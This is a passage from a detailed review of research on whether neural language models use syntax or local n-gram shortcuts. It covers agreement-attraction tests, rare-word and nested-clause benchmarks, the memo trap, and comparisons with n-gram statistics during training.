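A model could still pass many of these pairs with a linear rule. If the ungrammatical sentence has no negation, the model could just check whether a negative word occurs anywhere before "anymore" or "ever". To exclude that rule, a test needs ungrammatical sentences with the negation in the wrong place, such as "The man who did not call has ever smiled".

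## Test sentences in which the nearest noun points to the wrong verb

The most common way to test whether a model uses syntax is to give it sentences with attractors. Psychologists were already using such sentences to study people's agreement mistakes when researchers began using them widely on neural networks in 2016.

### How attractors separate local cues from structure

In the full design, the experimenter varies the number of each noun separately, which gives four combinations.

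| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | Verb favored by the last two words |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parent … | smiles | smiles |
| The farmer near the parents … | smiles | smile |
| The farmers near the parent … | smile | smiles |
| The farmers near the parents … | smile | smile |

A trigram model picks the same verb after "the parent" whether the subject is singular or plural, so it must get one of those two sentences wrong. The same is true after "the parents". The model therefore gets exactly half of the verbs right, whatever its counts are, and so does any other model that ignores the subject. If a model scores well above 50% across all four combinations, the subject's number must be affecting its choice.

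A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would still get all four right, so a test also needs sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where "smiles" agrees with the second noun.

### From Wikipedia sentences to nonsense

Linzen and colleagues took their test sentences from Wikipedia and trained small LSTMs in several ways. They trained one network only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and gave it the correct answer after every training example. They trained another as an ordinary language model.

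The network trained on verb number was wrong in 0.83% of all sentences, in about 6% of those where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and in 17.6% of those with four attractors. A rule of agreeing with the most recent noun would always be wrong when that noun is an attractor. The network that received only nouns was wrong in 40 to 46% of sentences where the last noun was an attractor, and in up to 84% of those with four. The words between the nouns must therefore have helped the full network find the subject. It relied heavily on small words such as "that". With one attractor inside a relative clause, it was wrong in 9.9% of sentences when the clause began with such a word and in 25% when it did not, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

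The language model did much worse. Its error rate was 6.78% overall and 32.6% on a sample of sentences with one attractor. A far larger language model from Google still had an error rate of 28.5% on the same sample. On the hardest sentences, the small model scored below chance, so the attractors biased it towards the wrong verb rather than just making it guess. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words is not enough for a network to learn agreement.

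*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) showed that this was too pessimistic. Its larger, better-tuned LSTM, trained to predict words, did nearly as well on the same Wikipedia test as the network trained directly on verb number.

Gulordava and colleagues also noticed that a network can get an attractor sentence right without using syntax. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a plural verb is likely because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Such associations can span any distance, so an n-gram baseline will not detect them. To remove them, Gulordava and colleagues replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the network had to give "finds" a higher probability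 than "find".

The table shows accuracy on the original and nonsense sentences. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

| Model and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model, original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 5-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
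| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as a model that always chose the more frequent of the two forms, so it made almost no use of the context. The full LSTM's accuracy fell by about 7 points in three of the languages and 14 in Hebrew. Word associations therefore contributed to the LSTM's success but do not explain most of it.

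The LSTM limited to five words had the same window as the 5-gram model but did much better. It could apply what it had learned about singular and plural words to combinations it had never seen. So a model can use only nearby words and still generalize in a way n-gram counts do not allow.

The English scores are based on only 41 original sentences. The nonsense sentences also keep the nouns and verbs in the same order, so a network could still pass some of them with a linear rule. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", which has no history of appearing with particular verbs, and adds up to three attractors. It concludes that models can generalize beyond familiar noun-verb pairings.

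### A network that ignored the subject

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, went back to meaningful sentences but used templates to build about 350,000 minimal pairs. They trained an LSTM on the same Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues used, and compared it with a 5-gram model and with people recruited online.

| Construction | Example (right / wrong) | 5-gram | LSTM | People |
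|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The author laughs / laugh | 79 | 94 | 96 |
| Clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer smiles / smile | 79 | 99 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile / smiles | 50 | 56 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50 | 50 | 85 |
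| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 50 | 84 | 78 |

The LSTM scored 99% on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", so it wasn't simply agreeing with the first noun. But it did little better than the 5-gram model whenever another noun came between the subject and the verb. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences were harder than the few English ones Gulordava and colleagues had found in a small collection of hand-analyzed text.

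Breaking the averages down by combination of nouns shows that the number of the subject made practically no difference to the LSTM's choice of verb. In sentences like "The author that the minister likes laughs", it chose the singular verb 83% of the time. When the subject became "authors", it still chose the singular verb 82% of the time, so it was right in only 18% of cases. When the nearer noun was "ministers", it chose the singular verb in 51% of cases with a singular subject and 50% with a plural one. Its choices depended on the nearer noun, along with a general bias towards singular verbs. People, by contrast, chose the singular verb in 96% of cases after "The author that the minister likes" and in 23% after "The authors that the minister likes".

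### Sorting French sentences by the shortcuts that solve them

*Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* by Bingzhi Li, Guillaume Wisniewski and Benoît Crabbé tests whether transformers do better, using a rule of written French. A past participle used with "avoir" (to have) agrees with its object if the object comes first. In "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the offers that the director has accepted), the participle "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is plural. The object is never next to the participle, and the words in between can differ from it in number.

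The three researchers extracted 68,497 such sentences from French books and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural participles. The LSTM was right in 80.8% of cases and the transformer in 93.5%. They also measured how often four shortcuts give the right answer.

| Make the participle agree with … | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| The first noun | 69.5 |
| The last noun before the participle | 88.6 |
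| The last word that shows number | 60.3 |
| The number shown by most of the preceding words | 70.0 |

A rule that always agrees with the last noun scores higher than the LSTM and comes within five points of the transformer, so the average scores cannot show that either network uses syntax. The researchers therefore sorted the sentences by how many of the four shortcuts give the right answer. Each example below should continue with the plural "acceptées".

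| Shortcuts that work | Example | Share of sentences (%) | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Les offres que les directeurs ont … | 47 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 3 | Le nombre d'offres qu'ils ont … | 19 | 84.0 | 95.1 |
| 2 | Les offres qu'il a … | 13 | 66.5 | 89.5 |
| 1 | Les offres que le directeur a … | 16 | 55.7 | 84.2 |
| 0 | Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a … | 5 | 34.9 | 74.1 |

The last example means "the number of offers that the director has accepted". Its first noun ("nombre"), its last noun ("directeur") and the last word that shows number ("a", meaning "has") are all singular, as are most of its words.

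A model that used any of these four shortcuts, or took a vote among them, would get every sentence in this group wrong. It could still score 95.4% overall, because the group contains less than 5% of the sentences. The transformer's 74.1% on this group must therefore come from something other than the shortcuts, while the LSTM's 34.9% is about what we would expect from a network that mostly follows them.

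The researchers then shuffled the words before the participle. In the easiest group, both models still got almost 90% right, so those sentences require hardly any information about word order. In the hardest group, where word order matters most, the transformer fell from 74.1% to 32.6%. The LSTM fell only from 34.9% to 30.2%, so it had been making very little use of word order in those sentences.

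The list of shortcuts left out agreement with the noun directly before "que" (that), however. In "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées", that noun is "offres", which gives the right answer. In 2023, *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, by Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, added this as a fifth shortcut. It is right in 95.7% of the sentences, more often than the paper's newly trained transformer (94.6%) or LSTM (82.1%). It also gives the right answer for over two-thirds of the 3,149 sentences on which the other four shortcuts all fail, leaving 987. On these, the transformer scored 76.1% and the LSTM 40.2%. The fifth shortcut therefore does not explain the transformer's success on the hardest sentences, though there may be other, unidentified shortcuts.

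The correct participle is plural in 99% of the hardest sentences but singular in 94% of the easiest. Both networks are better at singulars, which are more common in French, so part of the drop in accuracy between the groups comes from this bias. A fairer baseline for the hardest group is each network's average accuracy on plural participles, which was 86.2% for the transformer and 57.2% for the LSTM. On the hardest group, the transformer still scored 10 points below this baseline and the LSTM 17 points below.

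Li and colleagues also tested agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a relative clause. The transformer got 98.9% right overall and 94.1% in the hardest group, even though the agreeing words were about twice as far apart as in the participle sentences. One reason may be that the training text contains far more examples of subject-verb agreement. Nearly every sentence has one, but only 0.35% contain a participle of this kind, and a tenth of those break the agreement rule.

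To find out which words the transformer used, they blocked its direct access to certain words when it predicted the verb. Blocking "que" lowered accuracy on participles from 94.6% to 78.8%, but on subject-verb agreement only from 98.9% to 96.7%. This fits French grammar, in which "que" connects the participle to its object but has no role in the agreement of the main verb. However, a model that used the noun before "que" would also need "que", so the result does not show whether the transformer used the grammatical rule or the fifth shortcut. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that several kinds of agreement in English depend on overlapping parts of the network.

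### People make attraction errors too

An attraction error does not prove that a model relies on n-grams, because people make the same kind of error. Speakers who know English grammar are still more likely to say "The key to the cabinets are rusty" than "The key to the cabinet are rusty". According to one theory, a reader who reaches "are" searches memory for a plural subject and sometimes retrieves "cabinets" because it is plural, even though it is not the subject.

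In the Italian part of their experiment, Gulordava and colleagues gave people the same choices as the LSTM. People got 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense sentences right, about 3 points more than the LSTM in each case. Both people and the LSTM became less accurate as the number of attractors rose. Errors on attractor sentences therefore don't rule out that the LSTM uses grammar, since Italian speakers make them too.

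The usual reply is that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. A model that relied on the last few words would make mistakes when a misleading noun is close to the verb, but not when it is far away. In "The farmers that the parent loves swim", the subject of "loves" comes directly before it, and the other noun is at the start of the sentence. Marvin and Linzen found that people were right in only 78% of such cases, compared with 84% for the LSTM, although people did far better than the LSTM when the misleading noun was the nearer one. They infer that interference depends on closeness in the LSTM and on grammatical role in people, who seem to confuse the two subjects. However, their participants also made many errors when both nouns were plural, and confusing the subjects would not explain those errors.

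Arehalli and Linzen, in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (2024), compared LSTMs with the results of six experiments on people. Like people, the LSTMs were more affected by plural attractors than by singular ones. But they did not reproduce the effect of syntactic distance, which is measured by phrase structure rather than word count. They also did not reproduce people's tendency to use a plural verb more often after words like "gang" when they think of the members separately. GPT-2 made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its errors were not consistently more like those of people. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) applies this kind of error analysis to models at different stages of training.

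### Where transformers part from human readers

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters, using sentences from a reading experiment by Matthew Wagers and colleagues (2009). People in that experiment read the incorrect "were" faster in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed" than in the same sentence with "poster". The plural noun apparently made the error less noticeable. The effect appeared only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong.

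All eleven transformers showed this effect. On average, the surprisal of the wrong verb was 2.4 bits lower when the second noun was plural, which makes the verb about five times as probable. Short n-grams are an unlikely cause. The word "unsurprisingly" comes between the noun and the verb, and "posters unsurprisingly" is so rare that an n-gram model would probably back off to "unsurprisingly" alone and so give "were" the same probability in both sentences.

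When the verb was correct, the second noun made almost no difference to the transformers, just as in people. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because it follows largely from how surprisal is calculated. The wrong verb's surprisal fell from 12.7 to 10.4 bits, which means its probability rose from about 0.00015 to 0.0008. The correct verb had a surprisal of about 5.5 bits, or a probability of 0.022. Even if it lost all the probability that the wrong verb gained, its surprisal would rise by only 0.04 bits. Any model that strongly favors the correct verb would therefore show the same asymmetry. A model that mainly followed the nearest noun would not, because a plural noun would make the correct singular verb much less probable.

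The transformers and people differed more on sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", in which the verb directly follows its subject and the misleading noun comes earlier. People again showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong. Eight of the transformers also showed it in that case. A trigram model could not, because the two words before the verb are "the officer" whether the sentence starts with "The marine" or "The marines". But the transformers also showed effects that did not occur in people, some of them opposite to what theories of attraction predict. Their results varied, and none reproduced the full human pattern. Errors that differ from people's are therefore not necessarily n-gram errors.

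Von der Malsburg and Padó mention another possible reason for the similarities. Training text contains people's attraction errors, and a model may have learned to imitate them. If so, a high probability for the wrong verb could be a good prediction of what people write.

### Word forms with more than one function

Languages differ in how clearly they show that a noun phrase cannot be the subject. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) studies syncretism, in which a single form serves several grammatical functions. The German plural article "die" can introduce a subject or a direct object, but the dative "den" cannot introduce a subject. German speakers make more agreement errors after "Die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen" (the position against the demonstrations) than after "Die Stellungnahme zu den Demonstrationen" (the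 position on the demonstrations).

A trigram model should show the same difference, because "die Demonstrationen" can be the subject of a plural verb and "den Demonstrationen" cannot. The German version of GPT-2 did not clearly show it. Making the second noun plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 0.60 with "die" and 0.66 with "den", with standard errors around 0.3. Turk and Neu count German as a match with human behavior in their abstract, but acknowledge in their discussion that the models underestimate this contrast.

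The English results look more human. In "The statue in the elves' gardens", the plural "gardens" could be the subject of another sentence, but the possessive "elves'" could not. Changing "garden" to "gardens" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.0, while changing "elf's" to "elves'" lowered it by only 0.54. People also make more errors with "gardens". But only "gardens" comes directly before the verb, so local word statistics could produce the same difference. The German sentences avoid this problem because the same noun is in the same place in both versions.

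In Turkish, syncretism made no difference to attraction in either people or models. In Russian, the models matched people only partly. Some Russian singular nouns have the same form as a plural, and these mislead people but did not mislead the models in the same way. Turk and Neu suggest that the models make more use than people do of the rest of the sentence, which shows that the noun is singular. A model that relied on how often a noun form and a verb occur together should have been misled at least as easily as people.

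## Tests of large models with rare words, nested clauses and familiar phrases

Attractor sentences vary the number of a noun, but most of their words are common, so a large model could have memorized many of their short word sequences from its training text. Filling the same sentences with rare words makes memorization a less likely explanation for correct answers. Researchers have also tested models on familiar phrases where the usual next word is wrong.

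### BLiMP with rare words

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 sets of BLiMP three times, keeping the grammatical contrasts but drawing the nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different frequency band each time. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, the rare ones about once per million, and the very rare ones between once in 6 million and once in 60 million. Each version has 67,000 sentence pairs. A typical pair with common words is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and a typical pair with rarer words is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

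A backoff model could not reliably choose the right sentence in the second pair. If neither "this reformist" nor "these reformist" occurs in its training text, it uses the frequency of "reformist" alone, which is the same for both sentences. Its choice between "this" and "these" then depends on the words before the noun, so it would make the same choice if the noun were "reformists". On a test with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, it would get half of the pairs right.

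White and Arase tested seven models with about 4 to 72 billion parameters: two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (2026) and older models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They also looked up pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English.

| | Original BLiMP | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
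| Linked word pairs that never occur in the collection (%) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |
| Average accuracy of the seven models (%) | 79.7 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 |

Accuracy barely changed, even though nearly all the familiar word pairs disappeared. Between the common and the very rare words, it fell by 0.6 points in the most stable model and 2.6 points in the least stable. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most to the least frequent words, which makes each word about 13 times less probable. But both sentences in a pair became less probable, so the grammatical one usually remained the more probable of the two.

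Stored sequences of whole words therefore cannot explain most of the models' success, but sequences of word pieces might explain some of it. The models split rare words into several pieces, and sentences with very rare words have 14 pieces on average, compared with 9.7 for those with common words. The last piece of a rare plural may be a familiar ending, which a model could match to "these" without using the rest of the noun.

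The small average change also conceals larger ones in both directions.

| Contrast | Example with rare words (right / wrong) | Common words (%) | Very rare words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that can be passive | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman | 80.4 | 65.8 |
| Gender of reflexives | Every opa isn't slicing himself / itself | 97.4 | 90.1 |
| Determiner and noun (all sets) | The jockeys antagonize this / these reformist | 92.5 | 93.2 |
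| Verb after a relative clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes / chafe | 66.3 | 74.7 |

Accuracy falls when the answer depends on facts about a particular word, for example that "loll" does not take an object or that an "opa" is a grandfather. When word endings show the answer, as in agreement, accuracy stays about the same or improves.

Some of the decline comes from the test itself. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, most from sets on which the models had declined. On those sets, the share of decisions in which the speakers chose the intended sentence fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare words, and the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two speakers had answered as intended, the models' decline on these sets shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

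The improvement after relative clauses is the result most relevant to local word statistics. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the attractor is "sergeants", and the wrong verb form would produce the familiar sequence "sergeants have". In the version with very rare words, the attractor is "zombis", and "zombis have" is hardly familiar. White and Arase found that an attractor in such sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 points with very rare ones.

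This comes close to measuring reliance, because the structure stays the same while the familiarity of the words changes. It suggests that familiar sequences cause about 7 of the 24 points, and that the rest comes from something else, such as the grammatical number of the nearest noun. The estimate is rough, because the two groups contain different sentences and rare words differ from common ones in other ways besides familiarity.

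Chat models need a test other than comparing sentence probabilities. After training as a chatbot, the larger Gemma 4 model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in only 58.9% of pairs. When White and Arase asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes", it got 88.3% right. A chatbot's low score on sentence probabilities may reflect its training on dialogue rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

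### Nested clauses and word association

In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another. Adding a third gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", which is grammatical but hard to follow. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a benchmark of 9,720 questions about 360 such sentences, each with one to six nested clauses.

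Half of the sentences are plausible. In the other half, each noun has the other's typical verb, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that works out the structure can answer "What did the waiter do?" in either case, but one that picks the verb most associated with the noun will succeed only on the plausible sentences.

This shortcut relies on word association rather than n-grams. "Cat" and "meowed" are five words apart in the simplest sentence, and with six nested clauses the first noun and its verb are at least 25 words apart. An n-gram model with a short window could not connect them. The association also works in any order, whereas an n-gram is a fixed sequence.

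The table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did it. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Nested clauses | Plausible (%) | Implausible (%) | Plausible, with reasoning (%) | Implausible, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
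| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, the gap grows from about 4 points to 38. Madhusudan and her colleagues tested three models without reasoning (Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Averaged over these models and all question types, the gap is small for one or two nested clauses and exceeds 9 points for six.

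The gap depends heavily on the question. It averages 27.6 points when the question asks what a named noun did, but only 1.8 points when the question doesn't name the noun, as in "What did the entity that was chased do?" This is consistent with the models relying on word association, because the second kind of question gives them no noun from which to guess the verb. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did slightly better on implausible sentences, answering 20.4% correctly, compared with 14.8% for plausible ones.

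Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude across 36 combinations of depth and question type, but their table of Claude's scores implies an average gap of about 8 points. Both figures can be right only if large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average, or if the median ignores direction. The growth of the gap on easy questions is better evidence than the median.

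The two halves of the benchmark also differ in more than plausibility, because a separate procedure produced the implausible sentences and some contain unusual verbs, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Madhusudan and colleagues reply that word association is part of what makes a sentence plausible. This is reasonable, but it does not address the difficulty of the verbs themselves, and FreqBLiMP shows that rare verbs can cause errors. Comparing "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with "The dog that the cat chased meowed" would avoid the problem, because both sentences contain the same words.

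Reasoning nearly closed Claude's gap on easy questions but widened it on questions of medium difficulty, which include counting the participants. At every depth, the medium-difficulty gap was at most 5 points without reasoning and between 9 and 18 points with it.

The human results offer little guidance. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, and plausibility helped at some nesting depths and hurt at others. The models they tested are from 2025 and have been superseded, and no CenterBench results appear to have been published for their successors.

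### Familiar phrases that conflict with an instruction

With fixed phrases, the shortcut really can be an n-gram. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, invited tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks, including the "memo trap", which has 936 examples. In one, the instruction is to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", and the quote begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder".

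An n-gram model fails this item. Suppose, with invented counts, that "makes the heart grow" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "fonder" follows it 950 times. A 5-gram model scores "fonder" at 0.95. If "heavy" never follows "the heart grow" but follows "heart grow" in 20 of 2,000 cases, the model drops two words of context, with a penalty factor of 0.4 for each, and scores "heavy" at 0.4 × 0.4 × 20/2,000, or 0.0016. The instruction has no effect because its word "heavy" lies outside the model's window. A 7-gram model's window would include that word, but the full sequence would not occur in the training text, so the model would back off to the same answer.

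A transformer can still output "fonder" even though it has access to the instruction. In most of the model families McKenzie and colleagues tested, accuracy fell steadily as model size increased, and GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected by chance. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives exact figures for PaLM, a Google model.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
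|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (%) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| With one solved example (%) | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| With a solved example that includes reasoning (%) | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

The smallest model scored near chance, perhaps because it had not learned the phrases well and could not follow the instruction. Larger models had learned the phrases, which pulled their scores below chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that still larger models start to recover because they can ignore the familiar task and do the requested one, but they did not test this explanation. Reasoning helped every model except the smallest.

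McKenzie and colleagues point out a weakness in the task, which is that a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that finishes with "heavy". They suggest putting a full stop after each option, as in their printed example.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that smaller models still have the problem. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 on phrases it always completed correctly when given no instruction. When instructed to give a different ending, it still gave the familiar one 66.7% of the time and the requested one only 30.0%.

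Lou and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity using a change derived from a different task, in which a passage contradicts a fact the model has learned. This raised the share of requested endings to 53.3%. Failures on the memo trap may therefore come from both a general tendency to favor learned knowledge over the prompt and the word sequences themselves.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the larger models Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the memo trap. The two OpenAI models did better when they reasoned for longer. Claude's accuracy dropped when it began to use extended reasoning and then stayed level. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) still uses the task, with Llama 3.1 and the Qwen3 models. It counts an answer as correct only if the first complete line ends in the requested word, which allows for longer endings. None of these studies includes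 the leading models of late 2026.

In a related test, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026, *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*) gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 Italian proverbs, each with four invented endings and the option "None of the other answers", which was always correct. OpenAI's o3 got 86% right and Llama 4 Maverick 6%, although Llama could complete 88% of the proverbs unaided. Mensa and colleagues attribute the errors to memorized patterns.

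However, the most common mistake for most models was to choose a literal synonym of the true ending. For "Actions speak louder than words", such an ending would be "at higher volume compared to speech". A model that relied on the stored word sequence should assign that ending a very low probability. It seems more likely that the models matched endings by meaning, perhaps combined with a bias against choosing "none".

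### Familiar sentence patterns with the wrong words

In the memo trap, a model follows familiar words instead of the prompt's instructions. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure, in which a model responds to a familiar sentence pattern even though the words make no sense. A model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

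The two questions have the same sequence of parts of speech, which Shaib and colleagues call a syntactic template. Despite the name, a template doesn't represent phrases nested inside other phrases. It is closer to the part-of-speech 5-gram model that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues ran on BLiMP, since both depend on the order of parts of speech.

To test the effect under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own template. They then tested the model with changed wording or with a template from another type of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, with 13 billion parameters.

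| Wording | Usual template (%) | Template of another type of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

The model had associated each type of fact with a particular phrasing. Accuracy fell by more than half when a fact was phrased using a template from another type, even though all the templates stated only that two things were related. Reversing the meaning made almost no difference.

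But the row with random words is the most direct test of the template because it keeps only the parts of speech. Accuracy there fell to 13%, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of this experiment. Replacing key words with synonyms or opposites left the other words unchanged, so the model may have relied on familiar words at least as much as on the order of word classes.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models without this extra training. When they reworded instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with templates they classed as familiar and 36% with the others. This evidence is weaker because they classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model had already answered that example correctly with it. A model that was only sensitive to phrasing would show a similar drop. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o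 had trained on these templates.

They did not test reasoning models, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. A fair test of newer models would take its familiar templates from the training text instead of the model's own answers, and would include random words of the same parts of speech.

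## How closely predictions follow n-gram probabilities on ordinary text

The tests described so far mostly use sentences written for testing. Researchers have also compared the predictions of neural and n-gram models word by word on ordinary text, which measures their similarity across a whole language instead of in a few constructions. The predictions agree closely, but a model with a perfect command of syntax would also agree closely with n-gram counts.

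### From counts to a comparison

The n-gram counts should ideally come from the text the neural model learned from, which can run to trillions of tokens. A table of every five-token sequence in 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid the table by using a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that begin there. For the text "the key to the door", sorted alphabetically, the list is:

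1. door
2. key to the door
3. the door
4. the key to the door
5. to the door

Entries that begin with the same sequence are next to each other in the list. "The" begins entries 3 and 4, so its count is 2, while "the key" begins only entry 4. To count a sequence, a program needs to find only the first and last entries that begin with it, which takes less than 20 milliseconds on average for a sequence of any length.

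Stupid backoff, the method in the earlier cabinet example, then turns the counts into scores. As a formula, with C for a count and c₁ to cₖ for the words of the context, the score of the next word w is:

S(w | c₁ … cₖ) = C(c₁ … cₖ w) / C(c₁ … cₖ), if C(c₁ … cₖ w) is above zero

S(w | c₁ … cₖ) = 0.4 × S(w | c₂ … cₖ), otherwise

When no context is left, the score is the word's share of the whole text, which is called its unigram probability.

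The simplest comparison is the correlation between the log probabilities that the neural model and the n-gram model give to each word in a text. A regression can relate the neural model's log probabilities to several predictors at once. Its R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in those log probabilities that the predictors account for.

A divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next words, including those that did not occur. One such measure, the variational distance, adds up the differences between two distributions p and q and halves the total:

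d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" an n-gram model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, a neural model reverses those two probabilities, and the models agree on every other word. The distance is then ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

If the text continues with "are", a correlation uses only the probability each model gives to "are". It omits the probability of "is", so it does not show which verb either model preferred. Ordinary text is mostly grammatical, so the calculation rarely includes the ungrammatical form.

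### The order in which models learn n-grams

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 and saved 222 copies of each, called checkpoints, during training. They measured the surprisal of the same million tokens at every checkpoint. The models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model around step 1,000 of a million. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

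The text that the models generated changed as well.

| Training step | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|
| 100 | A row of commas |
| 1,000 | "a few of the first of the same of the world's …" |
| 10,000 | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |

A language model's similarity to one n-gram model partly reflects its similarity to another, because frequent words tend to be probable in any context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured this overlap using a divergence. Early in training, the models moved closer to the bigram probabilities mostly because they were learning word frequencies. Later, when they were already moving away from the unigram probabilities, they moved closer to the bigram probabilities in a way that word frequencies didn't explain. They then moved away from the bigram probabilities too.

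In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test. They generated text from n-gram models and measured how well Pythia predicted it at different stages of training. Pythia is a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints. In text generated from bigrams, each token depends only on the one before it, so relying on any longer pattern makes a model's predictions worse.

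Pythia's predictions of artificial unigram and bigram text improved until between steps 64 and 256, then got worse until about step 1,000. By then the models were evidently expecting longer patterns, so bigrams alone cannot explain their predictions. The predictions improved again later in training, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it. Late in training, the largest model's predictions got better towards the end of each artificial text, as expected if it was learning in context. Good predictions of bigram text at that stage therefore do not show that the model normally predicts from bigrams.

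### Word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning

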